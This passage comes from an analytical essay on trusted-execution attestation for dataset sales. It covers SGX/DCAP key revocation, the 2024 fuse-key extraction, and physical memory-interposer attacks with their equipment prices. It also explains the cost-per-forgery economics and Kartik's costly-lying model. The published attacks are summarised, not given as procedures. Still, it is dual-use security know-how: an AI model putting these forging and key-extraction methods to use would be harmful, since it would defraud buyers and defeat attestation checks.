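If an attestation key is stolen from one chip, whether the receiver can trace the false quotes to that chip depends on the signature scheme. SGX began on personal computers, and Intel did not want every quote to identify the machine that produced it, so it used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each machine had its own private key, but a single public key verified signatures from the whole group. Intel did not publish the group public keys, as *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* explains, so receivers sent each quote to Intel's Attestation Service to find out whether it was genuine. EPID was designed so that even this service could not identify the machine, but *CacheQuote* found a leak in Intel's implementation that let a malicious service link signatures from the same machine.

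This anonymity also protected anyone who stole a key. As *AGAPECert* (2022) notes, an EPID signature doesn't show which key in the group produced it, so a buyer who caught a false quote could not tell whether earlier quotes came from the same key. Intel could still revoke a stolen key if it found the key itself. If it found only a false quote, it could use the method that *CACTI* (2020) describes, which revokes the signer without identifying it. Intel publishes the bad signature, and every machine in the group then has to prove that it did not produce that signature. When Intel had neither the key nor a false quote, it had to renew the keys of whole groups, as it planned to do after SGAxe.

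Intel has deprecated EPID in favor of Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), according to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025). DCAP is the scheme behind the certificate chain described earlier. Under this scheme, Intel publishes a certificate for each machine (*MAGE*, 2020), and receivers can also download lists of revoked certificates (*SRAS*, 2024). Each machine's certificate includes a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a number unique to the processor.

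Every false quote signed with a stolen DCAP key therefore carries the number of the machine the key came from, so Intel can revoke that machine's certificate without affecting others. A marketplace could also watch for a machine number used by implausibly many sellers, though a rented server with many honest tenants would look much the same. The number also reduces honest sellers' privacy, because buyers can recognize a seller's machine from one sale to the next.

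### The 2024 fuse-key extraction

Intel can replace a machine's certificate but not the secrets it burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture. In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted two of these secrets from an Intel processor. The chip's attestation depends on one of them, Fuse Key 0, also called the root provisioning key. Despite its name, this key belongs to a single chip and is not the root key at the top of Intel's certificate chain. Ermolov could read it because Intel's microcode did not properly clear it after use.

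The announcement worried security researchers because anyone with a readable copy of this key could forge the chip's attestations. Lauverjat, in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, argued that the finding had no practical effect. The keys in the fuses are encrypted, and Ermolov did not have the "global wrapping key" that decrypts them. The only affected processors that supported SGX, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, had also reached the end of their supported life. Lauverjat wrote for Mithril Security, which sells TEE products and so had a reason to play the finding down, but Intel and Ermolov both accepted his point about the encryption.

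It is less clear how much protection the encryption still provides. Every chip made from the same mask, the template for printing the circuits, contains the same wrapping key. If someone extracts that key, an attacker can use it to decrypt any encrypted fuse keys copied from those chips. Lauverjat expected reading the wrapping key from the circuitry to be orders of magnitude harder than reading the fuses, and thought a software flaw was the more realistic danger. An attacker who already has the encrypted keys can wait for such a flaw. Intel could respond only by revoking the affected processors, because it cannot change their fuses.

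Lauverjat seems right that the extraction did not let anyone forge a quote. A cautious buyer could still refuse quotes from these models and would lose little, because few services are likely to depend on them.

### How long repairs take

When Intel can fix a flaw, it writes new microcode with a higher security version number. Computer makers include it in a BIOS update, which owners have to install. A machine derives its certification key partly from its security version, according to *Proof of Cloud*, so an updated machine gets a new key and a thief is left with the old one. Intel then changes its records so that quotes from the old version come back marked as out of date. The industry calls this process TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the TEE to be secure.

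Intel delays the final step because honest owners' machines would otherwise fail attestation before the owners could get the update. During this grace period, a thief's quotes also pass.

In *SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined how well this worked in practice by studying two products that relied on SGX. The study's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, also reports how quickly computer makers responded to six earlier flaws. The makers took almost two months after disclosure to release an update, though some products had a patch before the flaw became public and others waited several months or never received one.

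Intel took nearly a year to repair ÆPIC Leak. Its discoverers told Intel about the flaw in December 2021 and published on August 9, 2022. Intel had scheduled the recovery for March 2023, then moved it up to November 29, 2022. Until then, machines with the flaw could still pass attestation, even though the flaw and the code to exploit it were public.

Secret Network, the blockchain that later featured in the WireTap attack, admitted such machines for eight weeks. The researchers bought an inexpensive PC with the flaw, registered it by following the network's ordinary instructions, and extracted the shared seed that protects every private transaction. They confirmed the problem to the developers on October 1. Three days later, the developers stopped all registrations by revoking their own access key at Intel's Attestation Service. In November the developers reopened registration to processor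 types without the flaw.

The freeze did not remove the risk from nodes that had already registered. The developers estimated that 4 percent of them were potentially vulnerable. The owner of such a node already had an encrypted copy of the seed and could extract the seed at home at any later time. Revocation also comes too late for a dataset buyer who has already paid. When he learns that Intel has revoked the seller's certificate, he knows when he received the quote but not when someone stole the key, so he cannot tell whether the quote was genuine.

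Some applications never stop accepting vulnerable machines. CyberLink's PowerDVD, which plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, used SGX to protect the discs' decryption keys. Requiring customers to update their BIOS before watching a film was impractical, so CyberLink accepted machines that Intel rated out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues used the Foreshadow attack, by then four years old, to extract the attestation keys from one of these machines. They ran CyberLink's enclave program outside SGX, signed its quotes with those keys, and received the disc keys from the company's server.

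The dataset buyer faces a similar choice. If he rejects proof from every machine without the latest update, some honest sellers can no longer prove the quality of their datasets, and more sellers with poor datasets can hide among them.

### Leaks that nobody notices

Revocation depends on someone reporting that a key was stolen. Researchers publish their attacks, but a seller who extracts a key privately has reason to keep quiet, and her chip keeps working normally. SGX.Fail says that nobody can know for certain whether others had attacked Secret Network before the freeze.

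Intel has no patch for thefts with an interposer, so it cannot retire the old keys by issuing a new security version. It could revoke an individual machine's certificate, but only if it learned which machine was involved. A buyer who pays for a 0.8 dataset and receives a poor one might suspect that the quote was forged, but would have trouble proving it, because the test program may have scored the data badly. The number of revoked certificates is therefore a poor guide to how many keys thieves have taken.

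### Checks on the machine's location and owner

Many operators now check whose machine produced a quote because they cannot count on revocation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveyed the blockchain networks that responded publicly to WireTap and TEE.fail. None of them planned to admit machines based on a valid quote alone. A thief could previously use a key from any genuine processor, but the new checks require a key from a particular set of machines, which the thief may be unable to access physically.

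Google now publishes a registry of the servers that run its TDX virtual machines. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes how the receiver takes the PPID from the quote's certificate and looks it up in the registry. The entry gives the server's location and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts a fingerprint of the customer's virtual machine into the quote, so that one customer cannot pass off another's quote as their own. Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its verification software. The lookup takes a single web request but works only for Google's servers.

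A seller with a server in her basement would fail this check. To pass, she would have to rent a virtual machine from Google and run the test program there. To forge the score with an interposer, she would have to get past Google's guards or recruit one of its technicians. She would also lose the control of the hypervisor and the BIOS that Fabricked and DDRop require. However, the buyer has to trust Google's staff and records.

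Intel has designed a similar check that any hosting company could use, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. The machine's owner, or a cloud company acting for the owner, signs a statement that the machine with a given identity number belongs to the owner. The receiver compares that number with the one in the quote. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, write that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and they let receivers decide which signers to accept. Their draft has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. It recommends short lifetimes, but Intel's tool sets five years by default. An owner who sells a machine can reset it, which changes its number and makes the old endorsement useless, but a thief can leave the number unchanged.

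*Proof of Cloud* proposes a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records which software started the machine. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the quote includes a fingerprint of the TPM's key. This catches an attacker who runs the TEE at home while forwarding the receiver's questions to a TPM in a real data center, because the two sets of evidence do not match. On a server that a customer rents whole, the TPM also confirms which hypervisor is running. The team built a working version on Google Cloud. The design depends on the processor's keys being safe. Someone with a stolen attestation key could probably write the expected fingerprint into a false quote, so the receiver should still check that the PPID belongs to the provider.

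The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, maintains a database of approved hardware. Human witnesses currently confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control. zkVerify (2025), which verified the proofs from one witnessing session, describes random challenges to the machines and live checks of their quotes. That session covered five machines, with a sixth to follow. Witnessing each processor is slow. Some of the networks behind the effort also need approved machines themselves, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

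Secret Network uses an allow-list of individual machines. Its *Semi-Permissioned Model* dates the change to the WireTap and TEE.fail disclosures and exempts machines on Microsoft Azure, but according to its *Allowlist and machine replacement*, Azure machines now need approval too. An applicant gives a name that the community knows, puts down a deposit of 5,000 of the network's SCRT tokens, and waits for a seven-day vote. The vote establishes who owns the machine, but it doesn't prevent an approved owner from attaching an interposer at home. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter list, limited to processors known to be in physically secure places.

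| Check | What a forger now needs | Whom the receiver has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | Access to a server in Google's data centers, or a key from one | Google |
| Ownership endorsement | An endorsed machine, or the endorser's signing key | Whoever signed the endorsement |
| TPM signature | Matching evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified | The cloud provider and the TPM's maker |
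| Proof of Cloud Alliance | An approved machine, or witnesses who approve a bad one | The alliance's members |
| Secret Network's allow-list | A listed machine, or enough votes to list one | The network's voters and the machine's owner |

Except for the TPM signature, the receiver is relying on someone's records for these checks, and those records can be out of date. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) calls the result a point-in-time snapshot. An operator working with a forger could take an endorsed machine out of the data center without resetting it. The machine would keep passing until the endorsement expired or the provider corrected its inventory.

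*Proof of Cloud* relies on the data center's concern for its reputation. This seems reasonable when a stranger rents a server to sell one dataset. It fails if the seller is the cloud company itself, and it is doubtful if a government can secretly order the company to cooperate. In either case, the buyer needs a host that the seller doesn't control, and preferably attestation quotes from two chip makers, chosen so that no single government can compel both.

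## What a forged attestation costs

A seller who can't get a chip maker or a cloud company to sign for her has to attack a machine, which is profitable only if the attack costs less than she gains by lying. In the four-type example, the seller with a dataset of quality 0.2 gains 0.6 by passing it off as 0.8. If a dataset of quality 1 sells for $10,000, her gain is $6,000, and the equipment for several of the attacks costs far less.

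### The price of the equipment

Chuang and colleagues report that projects relying on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. The figure usually cited, about $170,000, comes from a survey of signal analyzers in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. These devices record what crosses the bus, and one with a large memory cost $170,000 to buy. The survey also listed two others for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so an attacker who needed one for a month could have paid less than a twentieth of that.

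SecurityWeek reported the prices for BadRAM and Battering RAM in one article and the price for WireTap in another. TEE.fail and DDRop report their own prices.

| Attack | Price of the equipment | What the equipment does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-bus study (2019) | $170,000 to buy, or $6,500 to $8,000 a month to rent another model | Records the addresses a program uses |
| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | Changes the data that describe a memory module |
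| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | Creates aliases on DDR4 |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Reads DDR4 traffic |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Reads DDR5 traffic |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Drops writes to DDR5 |

The drop from $170,000 to $159 overstates how much cheaper the hardware has become, because the later devices do less. Chuang and colleagues used outdated analyzers not designed for the job, and could watch only one memory channel on a server that may have sixteen. DDRop's interposer doesn't record anything. Most of the saving probably came from researchers working out how little an attacker needs to see or change.

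### What the price leaves out

The $159 for DDRop consists of $75 for the interposer and $84 for its controller, assuming a batch of ten. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that this figure excludes research and assembly labor. Nine researchers worked on the attack. If each had spent only one month on it at $10,000 a month, the research would have cost $90,000, more than 500 times the cost of the parts.

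A second forger can skip most of that. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team is releasing the board designs, the controller's firmware and the attack code. She still has to assemble the device and take control of the server's software.

TEE.fail took more preparation than one might expect from its price. The team built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, but then had to work out which memory addresses mapped to the one channel they could watch, and modify the operating system to put the enclave's data there. After that, a single signing operation was enough to leak the key. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack.

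The price lists also omit the server. This matters less for a seller who needs a server with a TEE anyway to produce honest quotes. If she gets caught, though, Intel may revoke the server's certificate, and she could no longer use the server for attestation.

A forger who owns the machine already has physical access to it. Access is harder to get if the machine is in a guarded data center, so *TEE Anchor* rates such machines as more resistant. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes using TEEs to check proprietary software, also calls for a neutral third party to host the machine.

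Mior needs no interposer, and neither does Shen and Qin's attack, which steals AMD's root seed. For a seller who owns a vulnerable server, almost all of the cost of these attacks is therefore labor.

### The cost per lie

A stolen key can sign many false quotes, so the cost of stealing it spreads over all of them:

cost per lie = (E + L + A)/n + m + dP

Here E is the cost of equipment, L of labor (including research) and A of access. The seller tells n lies before Intel or AMD revokes the key. Each extra quote costs m, which is close to zero once she has the key. Someone detects a given lie with probability d, and the seller then pays a penalty P.

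If an attack costs $1,000 and every other term is zero, one lie costs $1,000 and a hundred lies cost $10 each. Dividing by the $10,000 price of a perfect dataset gives the fixed forging cost c in units of t, which is 0.1 for one lie and 0.001 per lie for a hundred. The 0.2 seller gains 0.6 by claiming 0.8, so forging one quote is profitable for her when a perfect dataset sells for more than about $1,667. If she can tell a hundred lies, that threshold falls to about $17.

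Labor costs change the first of these results much more than the second. Suppose the attack also takes $20,000 of skilled work. A single lie then costs $21,000 and earns $6,000, but four lies earn $24,000 for the same total cost. A hundred lies cost $210 each. Labor costs can therefore protect a buyer from a seller with one dataset, but they offer little protection from a thief who sells many datasets or rents the key to other sellers.

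*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a similar calculation for ordinary software attacks, multiplying the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracting the cost of finding and developing the attack. That cost grows much more slowly than the number of victims, so an attack on a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

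The number of lies also depends on the chance of detection. If each lie has the same chance d of exposing the key, and exposure ends its use, the thief tells 1/d lies on average. The formula becomes

cost per lie = m + d(E + L + A + P)

With a 1 percent chance of detection per lie, she tells a hundred lies on average before she is caught, so a $1,000 attack again adds $10 to the cost of each lie, while a $50,000 penalty adds $500. When equipment is this cheap, most of the deterrence comes from the penalty, provided that someone can identify her and collect it. An anonymous software agent with no deposit at stake may lose only its key.

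### How the cost compares with the stakes

BuilderNet, the Ethereum network whose test copy Chuang and colleagues attacked, shows how larger sums affect this comparison. According to BuilderNet, its operators share the orders users send them. Chuang and colleagues say it processes millions of dollars in value each month. On at least one day in 2026, it exceeded 500 ether in the auction where builders bid to have their blocks accepted, and Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* names only one other builder that did so. At an assumed $2,000 per ether, that is $1 million in a day.

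A dishonest operator could not keep all of this money, because the winning bids go to the validators who accept the blocks. *TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes between the money a thief can extract over time and the total value in a system. An operator who could skim 1 percent of $2 million a month by trading ahead of users would collect $20,000 in the first month, twenty times the cost of TEE.fail's equipment. Skimming 0.05 percent would cover the equipment in that month.

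BuilderNet's first release, however, had three operators (Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind), all known to one another, and any of them could lose its place and its reputation as well as its equipment. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), a paper on bargaining inside TEEs, estimates how valuable a secret the threat of such losses can protect when cloud companies run the machines. In its example, any three of five companies could steal a secret together. The paper assumes a 0.5 percent chance of detecting a breach by one company and a higher chance of detecting a conspiracy, which for three companies is 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4 percent.

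Each conspirator stands to lose C if caught and otherwise takes a third of the prize ω. The theft doesn't pay as long as

(1 − 0.0441) ω/3 ≤ 0.0441 C

which means that ω can be at most 0.138 C. To estimate C, the paper takes a quarter of $15 billion in annual revenue from TEE services, discounts it at 10 percent to get $37.5 billion, and divides by five. Each company would lose $7.5 billion, so the threat protects a prize of up to about $1 billion.

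The result depends heavily on the assumption that a detected breach destroys a company's entire TEE business, and on a detection rate that nobody has measured. It also depends on who cheats. The same calculation gives a cost of about $38 million for one company acting alone. For a dataset seller whose whole business is worth $50,000, it gives about $250, less than the $6,000 she can earn from one lie.

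### When a bigger lie costs more

So far we have assumed that a forgery costs the same whatever the size of the lie. That is right for a stolen key or a faked measurement. Either can support any score with the same work, so a seller who has paid for one saves nothing by telling a smaller lie. Attacks that fake the measurement are also cheap to repeat. The Hacker News reports that Mior's memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts.

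If a seller corrupts the computation, a higher score can take more runs to get. Suppose she lowers the processor's voltage, as in Plundervolt, and each faulty run yields a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. She needs five runs on average to get at least 0.8, twenty to get 0.95 and a hundred to get 0.99. Battering RAM avoids the repeated runs by letting her change the score directly.

The cost also rises with the size of the lie when the seller fakes the data the TEE reads instead of attacking the TEE itself. Suppose the test program checks 1,000 records and reports the share that pass. At $2 a record, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.3 takes 100 fake passing records and costs $200, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 takes 600 and costs $1,200. If some records are harder to fake and she starts with the easiest, each further increase in the score costs more than the last. She also has to fake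 records again for each new dataset, whereas a stolen key works for all of them.

The cost of a larger overstatement rises most steeply with repeated testing. In the earlier example, three runs overstate the seller's quality by 0.025 on average, twenty by about 0.045, and 99 by 0.049. No number of runs can overstate it by more than 0.05, the largest sampling error.

Expected penalties can make larger lies cost more, even for a seller who forges with a stolen key. A buyer who pays for 0.8 and receives 0.2 has lost more than one who receives 0.7, and is more likely to complain. Suppose the chance that the buyer proves fraud is a tenth of the size of the lie, and the seller then has to refund the overpayment. A lie of 0.1 carries an expected penalty of 1 percent of $1,000, or $10. A lie of 0.6 is six times as large, but its expected penalty is 6 percent of $6,000, or $360, which is 36 times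 as much.

| Way of lying | How the cost changes with the size of the lie |
|---|---|
| Stolen key, or a manufacturer's own signature | Fixed |
| Faked measurement | Fixed |
| Random faults in the computation | Rises with the score the seller wants |
| Doctored records | Rises with the number of records, perhaps faster |
| Repeated tests | Rises steeply up to a limit |
| Refunds and fines after the sale | Rises if larger lies are easier to prove or bring larger penalties |

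Kartik's model assumes that the cost of lying grows with the size of the lie, which fits the doctored records and the penalties much better than the forged quotes. In a market where sellers disappear after the sale, only the fixed cost may remain.

### Published prices as a ceiling

Published prices put a ceiling on the cost of equipment. TEE.fail describes an interposer built for under $1,000, so no one needs to pay more to attack the same kind of server, and Intel cannot patch those servers to raise the price. For a software flaw, the published price stops applying once buyers refuse quotes from unpatched machines.

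The total cost can still be far above the published figure because of labor and access, or below it if someone knows a cheaper method. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) disclosed flaws in TDX firmware that could have let whoever controlled the server's software bypass attestation checks. Before Google patched its own servers, a forger who knew of a usable flaw might not have needed DDRop's $159 in parts. A cautious buyer should therefore treat the published price as the most that a forger who owns her machine will need to spend on equipment.

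AI is most likely to lower the cost of labor. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes how AI models at the two companies independently found a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code from which most hardware makers build their boot firmware. Google's Gemini-based system found it in May. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September by reading the code, without crash reports or testing tools. An attacker who reaches a machine while it starts up over a network can use the flaw to run code before the operating system loads. A seller who owns her server gains little from this, since she can already replace its firmware. But the flaw might give someone attacking another company's server the control of the BIOS that Mior requires, without a visit to the data center.

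Google's engineers also used AI when they reviewed the firmware behind Intel TDX. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* lists manual review, purpose-built tools and off-the-shelf AI, particularly Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The review found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses and possible improvements. Intel credits the findings to these methods collectively, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed.

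Language models have had more trouble exploiting flaws than finding them. *uGen* (2026) examined whether they could write working attacks on a processor's caches and speculative execution, the type of attack behind Foreshadow. Models working alone repeatedly made errors in reasoning and in where they placed instructions. A system of several agents that supplied the missing knowledge produced more reliable results. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) concludes that such agents reduce the expertise and operating cost that side-channel attacks require.

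Defenders have the same tools, and Anthropic's model also wrote a fix for the EDK II flaw, along with tests and detection rules. The maintainers disclosed the flaw in October, but in December manufacturers were still releasing the corrected firmware one hardware model at a time. Finding flaws faster helps the buyer less when the fix still has to reach every server, and it doesn't help against interposers. If AI cut the $20,000 of labor in the earlier example to $2,000, a single lie would cost $3,000 and earn $6,000, so even a seller with one dataset would profit from forging.

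## Kartik's model of costly lying

A buyer who knows that forging is profitable can't assume a quote is accurate. He may still learn something from it if faking a high score is harder for a seller with a poor dataset than for one with a nearly good dataset. In a 2009 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Kartik modeled how much a receiver learns in that situation.

### How the model works

The sender knows her type t, a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver knows only how common each type is. She sends a message whose literal meaning is "my type is x". He then chooses an action a, such as the price he offers. He would choose a higher action for a better type, and she always wants a higher action than he would choose if he knew t. The gap between these two actions is her bias, b.

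When the truth is t, claiming x costs the sender kC(x, t). C is lowest when the claim is true, and each further step away from the truth costs more than the step before. In Kartik's worked example, C is (x − t)², so a lie twice as large costs four times as much. (His online version has a stray minus sign before this expression.) The lying-cost intensity, k, scales the cost, and if k is zero, the model reduces to the cheap talk of Crawford and Sobel.

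Under the formula, raising a claim by the same amount also costs a better type less. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 costs a sender at 0.2 an extra 0.13k, but it costs a sender at 0.7 only 0.03k. A receiver can learn from a high claim only because this difference makes it worthwhile for good types to claim more than bad ones.

Kartik mentions three sources of lying costs: penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying a record, and people's dislike of lying. The last has some experimental support. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran a laboratory experiment in which senders could talk for free or burn money to make their words more credible. Senders preferred free talk, and high types began to burn money only when their interests diverged further from the receiver's. A model with Kartik's lying costs fit the results best. However, a seller who has already soldered an interposer is probably not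 very reluctant to lie.

For attestation, the falsification reading matters more. Kartik points out that the message can be evidence the sender has to submit. In that case, t is what the evidence would show if it were not falsified, and falsifying it is costly. A test score fits this description well, with t as the score that the agreed program would give the real dataset and x as the score in the quote.

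### Why everyone exaggerates

Suppose every seller told the truth and the buyer believed them all. Let the bias b be 1 and the lying-cost intensity k be 4, and let the seller's loss from the price be the square of its distance from her ideal price, t + b. A seller with t = 0.50 would then lie, because claiming 0.51 gains her about 0.02 from the higher price and her lying cost is only 0.0004. If k were 1,000, she would still tell a smaller lie, since claiming 0.501 gains her about 0.002 and her lying cost is 0.001. A small enough lie is worthwhile at any k because the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the lie, while the lying cost shrinks with its square.

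The buyer can work this out too, so he discounts every claim. A seller who told the truth would then look worse than she is. To be recognized for what she is, she has to exaggerate by enough that the seller just below her wouldn't gain by copying her claim.

All the types could stay apart in this way if claims had no upper limit, but the highest possible claim is 1. Types slightly below 1 would need to claim more than that to distinguish themselves. Kartik proves that, as a result, no equilibrium in which better types make higher claims reveals every type, however large k is.

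Partial separation remains possible. Types below some cutoff each make a different claim, and all of them exaggerate except type 0, which has no lower type to separate itself from. Types above the cutoff all claim to be 1. Kartik shows that an equilibrium of this form exists for every positive k.

Other equilibria may exist, but Kartik narrows them down with a test borrowed from Bernheim and Severinov. The buyer must attribute an unexpected claim to the type with the most to gain from making it, and must respond to higher claims with actions that are at least as high. Any equilibrium that passes has the form just described, apart from the behavior of the cutoff type. The test seems a reasonable demand on a buyer's software agent, which needs some rule for scores it didn't expect to see.

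*Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) found a similar split after adding small lying costs to the claims that bidders make before an auction. Bidders with values below a threshold reveal their values, and the rest claim the threshold value.

### The uniform-quadratic case

To get numerical results, Kartik assumes that types are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The buyer's loss is (a − t)², so the buyer sets the price equal to the expected quality. The seller's loss is (a − t − b)², plus the cost of lying.

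Let ρ(t) be the claim that type t makes. A seller who copies the claim of a slightly better type gains 2b for each unit of quality that the buyer adds to his estimate. Each unit added to her claim costs her 2k(ρ − t). If copying is to bring no profit, claims must rise with quality at the rate

ρ′(t) = b / (k(ρ(t) − t))

The worst type tells the truth, so ρ(0) = 0. The solution is easiest to read with t on the left:

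t = ρ − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kρ/b))

The amount subtracted is the exaggeration, which starts at zero, grows quickly, and levels off just below b/k. With b = 1 and k = 4, a seller who claims 0.40 has a dataset worth about 0.20, and one who claims 0.84 has a dataset worth about 0.60.

Setting ρ = 1 shows where the claims run out. No type above

1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

can separate. For b = 1 and k = 4 this ceiling is about 0.75.

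The actual cutoff is lower. A seller just under the ceiling would claim almost 1 and receive 0.75. By claiming exactly 1, at hardly any extra cost, she would join a group whose average quality is about 0.88. She does so, and so do the sellers just below her. Each newcomer pulls down the group's average, until the seller at the cutoff is indifferent. If t* is the cutoff, her condition is

b(1 − t*) − (1 − t*)²/4 = k[(1 − t*)² − (ρ(t*) − t*)²]

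The left side is her gain when the buyer values her dataset at the group's average, (1 + t*)/2, instead of at t*. The right side is the extra cost of claiming 1 instead of ρ(t*). With b = 1 and k = 4, t* = 0.62. The seller at t* claims 0.86 if she separates, and both sides of the equation are about 0.34.

If k is low enough, even the worst seller joins the group. Everyone then claims 1, and the buyer pays 0.5 whatever he sees. Moving the price from 0 to 0.5 is worth b − 1/4 to the worst seller, and claiming 1 costs her k. An equilibrium without information therefore exists when

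b ≥ k + 1/4

For b = 1, this covers every k up to 0.75. A bias of 1 is the point at which even the worst seller wants the buyer to think she is the best, so it is the natural value for someone selling a dataset. The table shows the outcome at b = 1 for four values of k.

| k | Highest type that could separate | Cutoff | Price paid for a claim of 1 | Average cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
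| 1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 1 barely helps the buyer, because only the worst 9 percent of sellers become recognizable. At k = 4 he can identify 62 percent of sellers exactly, and his average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.005.

The last column, in the same units as the seller's payoff, rises and then falls. Sellers as a group pay the most when the cost of lying is intermediate, because everyone lies a great deal at little cost when lying is cheap, and very little when it is very expensive. A marketplace that raises the cost of forging from a low level could therefore leave its sellers worse off for a while, with little improvement in information.

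### Who is fooled and who pays

The buyer is not fooled on average. He knows the formula, so he can work out a seller's quality from any claim below 1. For a claim of 1, he pays the average quality of the sellers who make it. The next table shows four sellers from across the full range of types, at b = 1 and k = 4.

| True quality t | Claim | Price | Cost of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
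| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The first three sellers receive exactly the price they would if nobody could lie, but they also bear the cost of lying. A seller at 0.6 would do worse by honestly claiming 0.6. The buyer would take her for a seller at 0.37, since that is the type that claims 0.6, and she would lose more from the lower price than she would gain by saving the 0.23.

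Kartik compares this waste with job applicants who get an education only to prove their ability. In the market for datasets, even sellers with good data would forge their quotes, because buyers already discount for forgery. An exaggerated quote therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that the seller had cheated the buyer.

In the top group, sellers with quality between 0.62 and 0.81 receive more than their datasets are worth, and those above 0.81 receive less. The best seller receives 0.19 less than her dataset is worth, but she is the only one in the group who tells the truth and so has no lying cost.

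### When the seller wants only a little more

With a small bias, the sellers at the top can divide themselves further. Kartik assumes that the same literal claim can be phrased in many ways and that choosing among them is free. Take b = 0.1 and a lying cost k below 0.0075. In one equilibrium every type claims to be 1, but types below 0.3 phrase the claim one way and types above 0.3 phrase it another. The buyer pays 0.15 for the first phrasing and 0.65 for the second. A seller at 0.2 would like a price of 0.3, so she prefers 0.15 to 0.65 and has no reason to switch phrasings.

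This is Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk among people who all tell the same lie. It can't happen in the dataset example, because every seller there wants the highest price and would choose whichever phrase the buyer rewarded more.

Kartik applied the model to organizations, where small biases matter more. A manager can listen to a better-informed but biased employee and then decide, or let the employee decide. For the uniform-quadratic example with free talk, Dessein had found that the manager should let the employee decide whenever talk could convey any information. Kartik's numerical analysis shows that modest lying costs reverse this result. If k is at least 1/4, listening is better for the manager at every bias.

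### Adding the option of silence

So far every sender has had to make a claim. Kartik then lets her withhold information by adding messages that cost nothing for any type to send, including silence. He does this for the case where every sender wants the receiver to believe she is the best type.

The earlier equilibrium still holds almost unchanged. The buyer treats a silent seller as type 0. Any higher type does at least as well by telling the truth, which is also free, so nobody gains by staying silent. Low types still separate by exaggerating, and high types still claim 1.

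When silence is allowed, the model includes the two theories that opened this subject as limiting cases. As k falls toward zero, all types end up claiming 1 and the buyer learns nothing, which economists call babbling. As k grows without limit, the cutoff approaches 1 and exaggeration vanishes. Each type then reveals itself by telling the truth, which is the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom found for hard evidence.

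Kartik also allows vague claims, such as "between 0.1 and 0.3". In the version he finds most natural, a vague claim costs the seller as much as claiming the value in its range closest to the truth, so this one costs a seller at 0.2 nothing and a seller at 0.05 as much as claiming 0.1. The buyer assumes the seller is the worst type that the claim includes, so the seller gains nothing by being vague, as with Grossman's box of apples.

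In the extension, every sender can make a claim, so silence always looks bad. But a seller without a working TEE can't make one, and her presence in the market gives the others an excuse for silence at any k. Harder evidence also may not always help. *The Limits of Verifiability* (Lizzeri, Lou and Perego, 2026) found that verifiable evidence helps communication when the two sides' interests differ enough but hinders it when they are close. A dataset seller and her buyer disagree about as much as two parties can, so harder evidence should help them.

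### When there is no highest claim

The top group exists because claims cannot exceed 1. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied the same problem with types that have no upper limit, as might be the case for a stock analyst's price forecast. They proved that an equilibrium revealing every type then exists for any k above zero. In their quadratic example, types start at 0 and the exaggeration follows the same formula as before, rising toward b/k without claims ever reaching an upper limit.

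At b = 1 and k = 0.1, high types exaggerate by almost 10 and incur a lying cost of almost 10. Cutting k further increases both, while the receiver continues to learn everything.

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) takes this further in a model with an imperfect language, in which even a truthful report contains some noise. The sender pays one cost for departing from the literal truth and another for leaving the receiver with a wrong belief. As the first cost shrinks toward zero while the second stays fixed, the report comes to reveal everything the sender knows, and her exaggeration and losses grow without limit. At exactly zero, the same kind of equilibrium conveys nothing. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally and note that a sender in that position would probably refuse to communicate if she could.

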